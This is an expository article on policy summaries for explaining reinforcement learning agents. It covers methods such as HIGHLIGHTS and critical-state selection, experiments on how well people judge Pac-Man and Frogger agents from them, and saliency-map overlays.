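# Policy summaries and abstract policy graphs for explaining reinforcement learning agents

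## What a policy summary is and what it is for

A policy summary is a short account of how a reinforcement learning agent behaves overall. It may consist of a few video clips, a handful of still situations, a small graph or some sentences. It is for people who have to decide something about the agent, such as whether to use it or how closely to supervise it. Some authors call it a strategy summary. *Agent Strategy Summarization* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2018) presented how to write such summaries as a distinct research problem within explainable reinforcement learning. The problem is still a fairly small part of that field. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and counts 29 on policy summaries.

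### A Pac-Man player

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent repeatedly observes its situation, acts, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new situation. Training adjusts the agent's choices to maximize its total reward over time.

One convenient example is the version of Pac-Man that agents play in *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018). Pac-Man moves through a maze, eating pellets. A regular pellet is worth 10 points and a power pellet is worth 50. For a limited time after eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can also eat the ghosts, for 200 points each. The ghosts chase Pac-Man with 80% probability and otherwise move at random.

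The *state* is the situation at one moment, including where Pac-Man and the ghosts are, which pellets remain and whether the ghosts are edible. The *actions* are the moves open to Pac-Man, at most four in any state. The *reward function* scores each step, here in points. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that gives the agent's move in every state, or a probability for each move if the agent sometimes randomises. A *trajectory* is a run of consecutive states with the moves the agent made in them. The states, actions and rewards, together with the probabilities of reaching each next state, make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such a task.

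Good play often means passing up points now for more later, and two quantities measure this long-term reward. The *value* of a state, V^π(s), is the total future reward the agent can expect from state s if it follows π. The *Q-value*, Q^π(s, a), is the total it can expect if it first takes action a in s and follows π from then on. Later rewards usually count for less, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by a discount factor γ.

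For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and Pac-Man is at a junction. Going right, he reaches a power pellet (50 points), an empty square, and then a ghost he can eat (200 points), for a discounted total of 50 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 200 = 212 points. Going left, he eats three regular pellets worth 10 points each, for a discounted total of 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. If both routes yield the same rewards from the fourth step on, the Q-value of going right is about 185 points higher.

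An agent has to learn these numbers. After each step, Q-learning, a common method, moves its estimate of Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received and s′ is the new state. The second term is the discounted value of the best next move. Pac-Man has far too many states for a table with one entry per state and move, so Amir and Amir used agents that compute each Q-value as a weighted sum of seven features of the state and the move, plus a constant. Larger agents use a neural network instead of the sum.

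With the features fixed, eight numbers therefore determine everything this Pac-Man will do. But a person can learn almost nothing from them about what it will do when two ghosts close in from opposite ends of a corridor. This is a general difficulty. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) cites older research on how people think about machines, which found that people are poor at working out a system's behaviour from its design.

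### Watching the agent and explaining single moves

Nobody can go through the policy state by state either. A small Pac-Man game might have 120 squares that Pac-Man can occupy, 30 pellets that are each either there or gone, two ghosts with 12 possible positions each, and four directions for Pac-Man to face. That gives 120 × 2³⁰ × 12² × 4 states, about 74 trillion.

Much of what an agent does is dull. Amir and Amir give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. Someone who watches long recordings of the agent instead of a summary may stop early or stop paying attention, and miss important moments.

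Their experiment tested this directly. They trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. Forty people recruited online saw clips of two agents at a time and chose which one should play on their behalf, with a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice. Some of the clips showed the first stretches of play, as if the person had watched until time ran out. These opening clips misled people most when they compared the best agent with the worst, which should have been the easiest comparison. Amir and Amir suspect that the best agent took more risks early in the game, and participants often described its play as risky. The opening clips did not show its real strength, which was escaping the ghosts, reaching a power pellet and then eating the ghosts.

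A *local* explanation accounts for one action in one state, for instance by listing the features that made Pac-Man turn left at a junction. A *global* explanation, such as a policy summary, describes behaviour across many states. Amir and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends medical treatment. A local explanation gives the reasons it prescribed a particular drug to a particular patient, while a global summary shows patients in various conditions and the treatment each would get. The local explanation usually comes after the decision, whereas the summary is meant to prepare a person beforehand.

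A person could in principle piece together an agent's whole policy from enough local explanations, but they would have to pick the states to ask about, and picking well takes much of the knowledge they lack. Amir and colleagues raise this objection to tools that let users query an agent's policy. They argue that these tools take a lot of effort and expertise to use, and that the user may never think to ask about the state that matters.

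Huber, Weitz and colleagues observe in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* that delayed reward makes individual actions even harder to judge. When Pac-Man turns away from a row of pellets to draw the ghosts towards a power pellet, it looks like a mistake until he eats the ghosts some steps later. Local explanations are still useful, and a summary can include them alongside the situations it shows.

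In their survey of global explanations, Amitai and Amir separate demonstrations of the policy from rule-based methods and from methods that put the policy or its decision process into a readable form. For example, one can train a decision tree to imitate the agent and then read the tree. Such substitutes usually sacrifice performance for readability, according to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A summary by demonstration instead shows what the original agent does.

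### The summarization problem

Amir and Amir state the task formally. Given execution traces, which are recordings of the agent at work, choose a set of trajectories

T = ⟨t₁, …, t_k⟩,

where each trajectory consists of l consecutive states and the actions taken in them,

⟨(s_i, a_i), …, (s_{i+l−1}, a_{i+l−1})⟩.

The number k is the budget, which represents the time and mental effort a person will spend on the summary. If attention were unlimited, the summary could show everything. In the Pac-Man study, k was 5 and l was 40, so a viewer saw 200 steps of play. The selected clips came from 50 simulated games.

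The unit is a trajectory because a single state and action often mean little without what comes before and after. For example, one second of a car's driving reveals very little. In 2019, Amir and colleagues formulated the problem slightly differently, with a summary made of k single state-action pairs and a method that can run a simulator of the agent. They also allowed for finding the smallest summary that meets some guarantee, such as covering a given part of the state space, instead of fixing k.

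Neither version specifies what makes one choice of T better than another. The designer of each method chooses that criterion, and methods differ mostly in this choice. A designer might favour states where a wrong move has serious consequences, states that differ from one another, states the agent meets often, or states from which a person could work out the rest of the policy. Whatever the criterion, the first version also excludes any situation that never came up in the recorded runs.

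### Extraction, representation and interface

Amir and colleagues divide the work of summarizing a policy into three components: extracting informative states, representing them in terms a person can follow, and presenting them through an interface. Their position paper offers this division as a plan for research, not a finding, but it is still useful because a summary can fail at any of the three points.

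*Extraction* takes the policy as input and returns a ranked selection of states, with the agent's action in each. Amir and colleagues expect that in most settings the selection will need to cover the states likely to interest the user, be short enough to review, suit the user's purpose and give some context, such as how likely each situation is.

Three approaches have been suggested for choosing what a policy summary shows. The first scores states directly, for example by how much the choice of action matters there according to the agent's Q-values. The second looks for the set of examples from which a learner could best reconstruct the policy. In the third, volunteers program their own strategies for the task, and the situations their programs treat differently suggest which distinctions people consider important.

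*Representation* concerns the difference between the data an agent computes with and what a person sees. In the running example, a search-and-rescue robot may take in raw readings from many sensors, while its operator thinks in terms of a map and the places where a building could collapse. Raw states that count as the same situation for the user therefore have to be grouped together. Domain experts can do this by hand, or an algorithm can group states in which many strategies lead to similar actions. Grouping also makes extraction easier because it leaves fewer states to choose from.

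The *interface* determines how the summary is presented and what the user can do with it. Video suits a robot or a car, but for a program that gives investment advice, plots of price trends with the recommended trades beside them would probably work better. Amir and colleagues also want users to be able to control what the summary shows. A rescue operator might ask for only the riskiest states, or describe a collapse and ask what the robot would do. They add that an interface could test how people generalise from a simple summary and then adapt the next one.

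The Pac-Man study automated the extraction part of this plan and kept the rest simple. Viewers saw ordinary game footage, which they could understand as it was because they had just learned the rules. The score was hidden so that they would judge the play itself, and they could not request more footage.

### What people need a summary for

The reasons for wanting a summary recur throughout this literature, and each implies its own test.

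| Task | What the person has to learn | How a study can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between agents | Which agent does better, or suits the person's aims | Show summaries of two agents and ask which one should do the job |
| Predicting actions | What the agent does in a given state | Show a state that was not in the summary and ask for the next move |
| Deciding when to take over | Which situations the agent cannot handle alone | Let person and agent work together in simulation and measure the joint result |
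| Foreseeing failure | Where the agent goes wrong, and how | Ask for the agent's blind spots |

The self-driving examples illustrate the third task. A driver who can anticipate where the car does badly is readier to take the wheel. Someone who has to approve a system or decide how much freedom to give it must also anticipate where it does badly, but has more time to do it. Summaries can also draw developers' attention to situations in which the agent acts poorly, as *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* notes.

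A summary that helps with one of these tasks may help little with another. Choosing between two Pac-Man players only requires ranking them, so crude evidence is enough. One participant in the Amir and Amir study justified a choice by saying that one agent "has more of the screen cleared". That can be a good reason for the choice, but it doesn't help predict which way the agent will turn at the next junction.

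People can also predict an agent's actions accurately without understanding the agent. If Pac-Man spends 95% of its steps in quiet corridors, a person who always answers "straight on" will be right about that often without knowing how the agent deals with ghosts. Amir and colleagues therefore propose that studies also score predictions separately for subsets of states, such as the important ones or the common ones. They also expect the best content for a summary to depend on the task. High-stakes states would be best for finding blind spots, and states where two agents act differently would be best for choosing between them.

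Even for a single task, the best summary depends on how the reader generalises from the examples. *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) tested this with simulated readers. Some inferred the agent's reward function from the examples and used it to plan, while others copied the actions the agent had taken in similar states. Each kind of reader reconstructed the policy most accurately from summaries built for that kind. In a simple grid world, no summary worked well for a kind of reader it wasn't built for, but in Pac-Man and a simulated HIV treatment task, some did better than others. Which kind of reader people resemble needs to be tested, and may vary from person to person.

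Asking people whether they have understood is not enough to test their understanding. When participants in Amir and Amir's study compared the middle agent with the best one, they chose correctly more often after watching clips selected for importance than after watching random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir guess that people who see a short summary assume it is sufficient because they do not know what it left out.

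### The forms a summary takes

The most common form of policy summary is a set of selected states or short clips that show the agent at moments when its choice of action matters. Teaching examples, an idea from machine teaching, are demonstrations chosen so that a particular kind of learner will infer the agent's objective or policy from them. An abstract policy graph groups states in which the agent behaves similarly into nodes and shows the agent's movements between them as edges. Surveys classify these graphs differently. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) places methods that group similar states beside those that select trajectories, as two ways of explaining long-term behaviour, whereas Saulières puts most such work under readable policies and readable decision processes. A text summary describes the behaviour in sentences. *From Actions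 to Words* (2025) proposes using large language models to write these summaries, arguing that people can take in only a few demonstrations and interpret the policy differently depending on which ones they see.

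## Selecting the states in which the agent's choice matters most

In a city, taking the next turn instead of this one may hardly change when a driver arrives, but missing a highway exit can cause a long delay. Amir and Amir use this contrast to explain what they call the importance of a state, which they define as

I(s) = max_a Q^π(s, a) − min_a Q^π(s, a).

This is the difference between the Q-values of the agent's best and worst actions in s. At the junction described earlier, going right was worth about 185 points more than going left, so with only those two moves available, the state's importance is about 185. In a corridor where both directions lead to similar pellets, importance is close to zero.

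The measure is older than policy summaries. Saulières traces it to work by Clouse in 1996, and researchers later used it to decide when one agent should advise another that is still learning. Amir and Amir used it to choose which states to show people.

### HIGHLIGHTS step by step

Their algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, runs the trained agent in simulation and builds the summary during play. It keeps a list of at most k clips, each with the importance of the state that earned it a place. It also keeps a running record of the last l states and actions. At every step of the game, the following happens:

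1. The agent acts, and the algorithm adds the state and action to the running record, dropping the oldest entry if the record is full.
2. The algorithm computes I(s) from the agent's Q-values.
3. If the list has a free place, the state gets it. If the list is full, the state gets in only if its importance exceeds the lowest on the list, and the clip with that lowest importance drops out.
4. After a state gets in, the agent plays on for a few more steps. The algorithm then saves the running record as the clip, so the viewer sees what led up to the choice and what came of it.
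5. The algorithm considers no other state until a minimum gap has passed.

In the Pac-Man study, each 40-state clip contained the important state, the 29 states before it and the 10 after it. The gap of 50 states kept clips from overlapping.

This procedure needs little memory, and developers can run it while the agent is still training. However, the required gap between selected states can make it miss a more important one. Suppose the algorithm selects a state with importance 30, and a state with importance 200 follows 20 steps later. The algorithm skips the second state because of the gap, and the first clip ends too early to show it. A version that worked through stored recordings could select the most important states first. Amir and Amir say that the algorithm is easy to adapt for offline use.

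### Keeping the clips different from one another

The most important moments in a game may all look alike. Five narrow escapes from ghosts in the same corner would fill the summary, but the viewer would learn little more from them than from one. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant in the same paper, changes the comparison in step 3. It finds the state on the list most similar to the new one and replaces that state only if the new one is more important. This requires a measure of distance between states, such as the Euclidean distance between their feature vectors.

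For example, suppose there is room for two clips and the agent meets four states, A, B, C and D, far enough apart to satisfy any minimum gap between clips. C resembles B, and D is more similar to A than to B.

| State met | Importance | HIGHLIGHTS then holds | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV then holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | A | A |
| B | 25 | A, B | A, B |
| C | 24 | B, C | A, B |
| D | 8 | B, C | B, D |

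HIGHLIGHTS compares C with A, the least important state on the list, and replaces A with C. It then rejects D, whose importance of 8 is lower than that of both remaining states. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV instead compares C with B, the most similar state on the list, and rejects C because its importance is one point lower. It then compares D with A and replaces A with D. Its summary therefore omits C, which has an importance of 24 but nearly repeats B, and includes D, which has an importance of only 8 but shows the viewer a different state.

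The result still depends on the order in which the agent meets the states. If the list fills on a first-come basis, as it does in HIGHLIGHTS, and the agent meets B and C first, both enter it without a similarity check. A and D are each less important than whichever of B and C they resemble more, so the summary ends up with two near-identical clips.

### The two Pac-Man experiments

Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS with the 40 people and three Pac-Man agents already described. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Each person made nine choices, one for every pair of agents under each of three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, the opening clips of play, and clips sampled at random.

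Amir and Amir report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct choice are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, and the odds ratio is the odds with one kind of summary divided by the odds with another. The ratio was 12.09 for HIGHLIGHTS against the opening clips and 2.38 against random clips. If people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, for example, a ratio of 2.38 would mean they chose correctly about 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. On the scale they use, ratios between 1.5 and 3 are small effects and ratios above 5 are large.

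The advantage over random clips, the more demanding comparison, was statistically significant for only one pair, the 400-game agent and the 2,000-game agent. Amir and Amir think that the two weaker agents were too alike to tell apart with any summary, and that the best and worst agents differed enough for random clips to suffice.

The second experiment, with 48 new participants, replaced the opening clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. This time HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips for all three pairs, with an odds ratio of 3.06, and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat them with a ratio of 5.15. The two algorithms differed significantly only for the hardest pair, the agents with 200 and 400 games of training, where the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Participants' explanations suggest that a clip of a ghost eating Pac-Man, included in the varied summary of the weakest agent, helped them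 choose, since they often cited it. People did worse on this pair with plain HIGHLIGHTS than in the first experiment, which might have inflated the difference, but the difference remained significant when Amir and Amir pooled the HIGHLIGHTS data from both experiments.

People's confidence did not match their accuracy in either experiment. In the first, they were more confident with random clips than with HIGHLIGHTS for one pair. In the second, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. They were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with HIGHLIGHTS on both the hardest and the easiest pair, but chose significantly better only on the hardest.

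Participants also compared two summaries of the same agent and rated which was more helpful. In the first experiment, they significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS only for the best agent, possibly because it had more skills to show. Another possible reason, according to Amir and Amir, is that the less trained agents had less accurate Q-values, which made the algorithm's estimates of importance less reliable.

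These experiments are good evidence that selecting states by importance helps people rank agents of different skill, at least in one simple game whose rules they have just learned. The experiments did not test whether viewers could predict the agent's moves. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV has nevertheless become a common baseline, and *From Actions to Words* still treats it as the standard video benchmark.

### How a terrible action distorts the score

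The importance score depends on the worst available action. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the score may not make sense when there are many actions, because agents will never consider the worst one.

Suppose a car has ten possible steering actions. Any action that avoids a crash has a Q-value of 100, and any action that causes one has a Q-value of −300. The table compares the importance score with three alternatives. The last column applies when the agent is equally likely to choose each safe action.

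| Situation | Safe actions | Max Q − min Q | Max Q − mean Q | Variance of Q | Entropy of policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road beside a wall | 9 of 10 | 400 | 40 | 14,400 | 2.20 |
| Traffic on one side | 5 of 10 | 400 | 200 | 40,000 | 1.61 |
| Single gap between obstacles | 1 of 10 | 400 | 360 | 14,400 | 0 |

The importance score is the same in all three situations because at least one action in each can cause a crash. A summary based on this score could therefore consist entirely of states from an empty road.

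Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, use the two measures in the table that do separate these situations in the expected order. They describe a critical state as one in which it really matters which action a robot takes, and offer two formal definitions:

- The entropy of the policy, H(π(·|s)), is below a threshold t. Entropy is low when the agent strongly prefers a few actions and high when it spreads its choices evenly.
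- The gap max_a Q^π(s, a) − mean_a Q^π(s, a) is above a threshold t. This compares the best action with an action picked at random, instead of with the worst one.

The entropy definition works only for agents that act randomly when their choice matters little. Ordinary training can produce an agent that nearly always takes the same action in a given state, even when the alternatives are just as good, and then every state counts as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with Soft Actor-Critic, which encourages an agent to act as randomly as it can without giving up too much reward. Even so, they found the Q-value definition more reliable, because a policy can raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the environment. For instance, if the simulator cuts off extreme steering commands at a limit, the agent can vary its commands beyond that limit without changing how the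 car moves.

They also removed near-duplicates differently from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. They recorded 10,000 steps of driving, took the 10% most critical states, grouped them into ten clusters by the activations of the neural network's last hidden layer, and showed the most critical state from each cluster. Because they clustered the states after collecting them all, the order in which the agent encountered them has much less influence on the selection.

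Saulières finds eight works that summarize a policy by critical states, but notes that they define "critical state" differently. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the example of a state where the gap between the highest and lowest scores exceeds a threshold. This is the HIGHLIGHTS measure with a cut-off, so the empty road would count as critical.

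Amir and Amir suggested the variance of the Q-values as another possible improvement. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, discuss an empty road where most actions make little difference but a sudden swerve would hit a wall. The variance may be low there, even though one could argue that the state is critical. The table shows that variance also fails to distinguish one fatal action among ten from one safe action among ten, and that it is highest when half the actions are safe.

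Spielberg and Azaria propose weighting each action by the probability that the agent will take it, which they think may come closer to human judgement. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) similarly defines importance as the amount by which choosing an action reduces the variance of the total reward, and counts the top 10% of states as critical. By a standard identity of probability theory, that reduction equals the variance of the Q-values weighted by the action probabilities. The weighting keeps absurd actions from inflating a state's importance, but it can also hide how much the choice matters. If a well-trained car always takes the only gap between obstacles, that action gets all the weight and the weighted variance is zero. The measure therefore needs action probabilities that give the alternatives some weight.

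Because learned Q-values contain errors, the gap between the highest and lowest tends to widen as the number of actions grows, even when all the actions are equally good. Suppose every action has the same true value and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The expected gap is then about 11 points with two actions, 21 with four and 55 with 200. A Pac-Man junction with four exits would score nearly twice as high as a corridor with two because of these errors alone.

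### When the agent misjudges the danger

All these measures rely on the agent's own Q-values or action probabilities, so they will rate a dangerous state as unimportant if the agent has not learned to recognize the danger.

Suppose a ghost is waiting around the corner to Pac-Man's right. If Pac-Man goes left, he can expect another 600 points. If he goes right, he eats one pellet for 10 points and then dies, so the true gap is 590. But suppose this agent has never learned to account for ghosts around corners and estimates 600 for left and 610 for right. It goes right, and the state gets an importance of 10. The power-pellet junction, with 185, ranks far above it, so the same error that kills Pac-Man also keeps his death out of the summary. Using the gap between the best and the mean Q-value does not help, since that gap is only 5.

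A summary can still include failures if the agent plays badly in a state it rates as high-stakes, or if a failure happens to follow soon after a high-scoring state. The clip of the weakest Pac-Man being eaten shows that this happens. But a viewer cannot treat the absence of failures in a summary as evidence that the agent never fails.

Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents. If a second agent did see the ghost and estimated the gap at 590, the average would be 300, which is higher than the score for the power pellet state. This works only if at least one of the agents has learned about the danger.

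Huang and colleagues, who also tested how critical states affect people's trust, treat missing states as informative. If a car's critical states include no red lights, a viewer may conclude that the car has not learned to stop at them, and may refuse to use it or be ready to take over. But the viewer has to know the task well enough to notice the omission, and a set of ten examples could leave out red lights because other states scored higher. Huang and colleagues point out that the viewer also has to generalize correctly from the examples to the robot's other critical states.

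Another remedy is to measure the stakes in simulation. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the true criticality of a moment t as

c(t, n; π) = E_π[R] − E_π′[R],

where R is the discounted reward from t onwards and π′ is a policy that acts at random for n steps and then goes back to following π. To estimate it, they run the agent up to time t, save the situation and record the reward the agent then collects. They return to the saved situation many times, make the agent act at random for n steps each time, and average the loss. The result is in units of reward, so in Pac-Man it would be a number of points.

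These repeated simulations are usually too slow to use while an agent is running, so Grushin and colleagues use quick scores, such as the gap between the best and worst actions, as proxies for true criticality and check how well the two match. They use this relationship to derive a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent could take while its expected loss stays, with high confidence, within a chosen tolerance. In the Atari game Beamrider, 47% of one agent's losses fell within the 5% of moments with the smallest margins. An imperfect score based on the agent's own outputs can therefore help locate failures, although about half of the losses occurred outside those moments.

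True criticality can also miss states where the agent chooses badly, because it measures how much worse random actions are than the agent's own. In the ghost example, the agent's move yields 10 points and a random move yields 305 on average, so the criticality for one step is −295. A list of the highest values would leave this state out, just as HIGHLIGHTS does. Finding such mistakes requires also looking for large negative values, or computing the gap between the best and worst actions from simulated outcomes.

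StateMask, a method that *RICE* (2024) builds on, also replaces actions with random ones. It trains a second neural network to choose the steps at which to do this, aiming to keep the agent's final reward as close as possible to the original. Steps where random actions make no difference are unimportant. Training discourages gains in reward as well as losses, so the network should learn to leave Pac-Man's fatal turn unchanged, which marks that step as important. However, StateMask compares total rewards, so a gain at one step could cancel out a loss at another.

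### Showing ordinary and difficult moments

Even a correct importance score does not show how often a situation arises. Amir and Amir found that participants sometimes based their choice on a single event, and recommended that summaries show how likely each situation is. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) selects moments by several criteria, called interestingness elements.

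| Element | How the method finds it | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and infrequent states | Counts of visits | Typical behaviour; rare or poorly explored situations |
| Certain and uncertain states | Evenness of the agent's choices among actions | What the agent has learned well; where it may need help |
| Maxima and minima | States whose value is at least as high, or at least as low, as that of every state observed to follow | Favourable and adverse situations |
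| Sequences | The most likely path from a minimum to a maximum, weighted by the value of its end point | How the agent gets out of difficulty |

Sequeira and Gervasio measure evenness as entropy divided by its largest possible value, so that having more actions to choose from doesn't inflate it. They take high entropy to mean that the agent does not know what to do. For Huang and colleagues' agents, it means that the choice hardly matters. Both readings can be right, because the meaning of high entropy can depend on how the agent was trained. Huang and colleagues rewarded their agents for acting randomly, whereas Sequeira and Gervasio count the actions their agents took during both training and testing.

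They tested these elements with Frogger, a game in which frogs cross a busy road and then a river, jumping from log to log to reach lily pads. They trained three agents. The first, tuned to play well, reached level 4.6 on average. The second could see cars from so far away that it became overcautious and often ran out of moves. It reached level 2.0. The third received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, twice the reward for reaching a lily pad. It never got past the first level.

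Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six of the 11 kinds of summary, with videos of all three agents side by side. Most summaries had four clips of about five seconds each. Participants believed the agents were human players, and judged how far each one could get and whether it needed help. The table shows how far their relative ratings of the three agents differed from the agents' actual performance, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the greatest possible difference.

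| Summary | Able to reach advanced levels | Needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent states | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent states | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| One clip of each element | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence from minimum to maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |

People who saw only frequent states had an excellent idea of how far each agent could get but a poor idea of which agents needed help. For people who saw only infrequent states, the reverse was true. People who saw a mixture of the two judged both well, with no more clips. But the summary with one clip of each of six elements led to poor judgements of skill and the lowest confidence, and Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that mixing so many elements confused people. Participants were most confident after watching a single sequence, and they ranked the agents fairly accurately. However,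 the effect of summary type on confidence was not significant overall.

None of the summaries made the third agent's problem clear. Participants thought it needed practice everywhere, but its main difficulty was getting onto the logs. This result is hard to interpret because the study measured the need for practice in each area by the number of deaths there. The agent never died in the river because it refused to enter it, so a participant who correctly answered that it needed practice on the river would have been marked wrong.

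The study also did not include a summary based on the gap between Q-values. It shows that the choice of criterion changes what people conclude about an agent, but not that these criteria work better than HIGHLIGHTS.

### Scoring whole trajectories

HIGHLIGHTS scores one state and adds the surrounding frames for context. Amir and Amir suggested scoring the whole trajectory instead, and Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, have since developed such a method. They multiply the usual gap between Q-values by a second term and average the result over the trajectory:

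I_τ = (1/|τ|) Σ ΔQ(s) × R(s, a).

Here τ is the trajectory, |τ| its number of steps, and ΔQ(s) the gap between the best and worst Q-values. R is an extra weight, not the reward. The best version tried was the state's value relative to the goal state's value, which gives more weight to states closer to success.

They collected good and bad trajectories throughout training and compared the five that each score ranked highest. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the top five by the Q-value gap alone earned 117 points on average, and all lasted 1,000 steps, the time limit. With the goal term, the top five earned 207 points and took 319 steps. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed arm up to a target height, the difference was small, at 68.8 steps against 70.0.

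They then took the best trajectory under each score and changed one step at a time, forcing the agent to take a different action there and then letting it follow its policy again. In LunarLander, every such change reduced the reward for the trajectory chosen with the goal term, but some changes increased it for the trajectory chosen by the gap alone.

These results show that the score finds good trajectories, but good trajectories are not necessarily informative. Weighting states by their closeness to the goal lowers the ranking of crashes and other failures, which a person supervising the agent most needs to see. Averaging can also hide a single decisive moment. A trajectory of 300 steps with one gap of 590 and 299 gaps of 5 averages only about 7 before the goal term is applied, whereas HIGHLIGHTS would pick out the state with the gap of 590. Because the trajectories come from the whole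 of training, some may also show behaviour that the finished agent has abandoned. When Clifford F and colleagues used only trajectories from a fully trained agent, they found that most were nearly identical in quality, so ranking them explained less. For such agents, they propose returning to the search for the few critical states within a single trajectory.

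## Adding saliency maps to a policy summary

Two agents can make the same moves for different reasons, and video clips show only the moves. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) studied an agent that beat the built-in opponent at Pong, a simple table-tennis game, over 95% of the time. After watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. They then measured which parts of the screen affected its choices. As the ball approached, almost nothing mattered except the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. Because the opponent and the ball are fully predictable, the researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of movements that works against this one opponent.

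They displayed these measurements as *saliency maps*, overlays that mark the parts of an input that most influenced a decision. A policy summary shows clips of what the agent does in selected states, and a map laid over each clip shows what on the screen influenced each choice. The maps explain only the decisions included in the summary. Saulières counts 32 works on saliency maps for reinforcement learning agents, and most of the experiments used Atari games.

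### Covering part of the screen

One way to compute a saliency map is to hide part of the screen and measure how much the agent's outputs change. Take the junction where Pac-Man can go right, to a power pellet and then a ghost, or left, to three regular pellets. Suppose later rewards add 400 points to both Q-values, making them 612 for right and 427 for left. The table gives invented results for hiding four parts of the screen, one at a time.

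| Covered part | Q-value of right | Q-value of left | Drop for the chosen move | Lead of right over left | Half the sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 612 | 427 | – | 185 | – |
| Power pellet | 400 | 427 | 212 | −27 | 22,472 |
| Ghost | 450 | 427 | 162 | 23 | 13,122 |
| Pellets on the left | 612 | 400 | 0 | 212 | 365 |
| Score display | 512 | 327 | 100 | 185 | 10,000 |

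Without the power pellet, Pac-Man cannot eat the ghost either, so going right loses all 212 points and the agent would turn left. The last row assumes that the agent uses the displayed score to estimate how much of the game remains.

Occlusion Sensitivity colours each part of the map according to the drop for the chosen move. Greydanus and colleagues use the measure in the last column, applying it to the policy network's outputs before the network converts them to probabilities. They blur each region instead of blacking it out, because a solid patch adds edges and colours that the network may react to. Testing every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 × 80 image takes 256 network runs per map.

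Both measures mark the score display as important, although covering it changes only the agent's estimate of how good the situation is, not which way Pac-Man turns. SARFA, the method in *Explain Your Move* (2019), highlights parts of the input that matter specifically to the chosen action. It compares action probabilities, which don't change when every Q-value drops by the same amount, so the score display would get no weight.

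Gradient methods are faster. They calculate how much an output would change if each pixel changed slightly, but these changes may not produce a realistic picture. Greydanus and colleagues found the resulting maps hard to interpret.

### Passing relevance back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the Q-value of the chosen action as the total relevance and divides it among the neurons of the previous layer according to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer back to the pixels, and the total stays the same throughout.

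Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 4, and its three inputs contributed 6, 2 and −4. A common version, the z⁺ rule, ignores negative contributions. The first input therefore receives 4 × 6/8 = 3, the second 4 × 2/8 = 1 and the third nothing. In general,

R_j = Σ_k (z⁺_jk / Σ_i z⁺_ik) R_k,

where R_j is the relevance of neuron j, the sum over k covers the neurons that j feeds into, and z⁺_jk is j's contribution to neuron k, or zero if that contribution is negative.

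On Pac-Man, the z⁺ rule highlighted nearly every object on the screen. Huber and colleagues changed the rule for the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in the image, so that each neuron passes all its relevance to its largest contributor. The first input in the example would then receive the full 4. They kept the z⁺ rule for the last step to the pixels. The new maps concentrated on the area around Pac-Man. LRP requires access to the network's internals, unlike covering parts of the screen, which requires only the agent's inputs and outputs.

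### A study of clips with and without maps

Huber and colleagues combined these LRP maps with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which selects important and varied states. They trained three agents on the Atari version of Pac-Man. One received the normal game rewards, another received rewards only for power pellets, and the third received an extra penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

Huber and colleagues first had to change the importance score. This version of the game has nine actions, some of which do the same thing in many states, and two of the three agents were clearly biased against certain actions. Those two agents had therefore learned little about the actions they avoided, so the lowest Q-value could be arbitrary. They changed the score to the gap between the highest and second-highest Q-values.

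The study had 133 participants in four groups. Two groups saw clips of randomly sampled moments of play, one without saliency maps (33 people) and one with the maps shown in green (34). The other two saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, one without maps (33) and one with them (33). Every summary showed five states, each with the ten states before and after it. Participants first played the game and passed a quiz on the rules, and the groups with maps also passed a quiz on how to read them.

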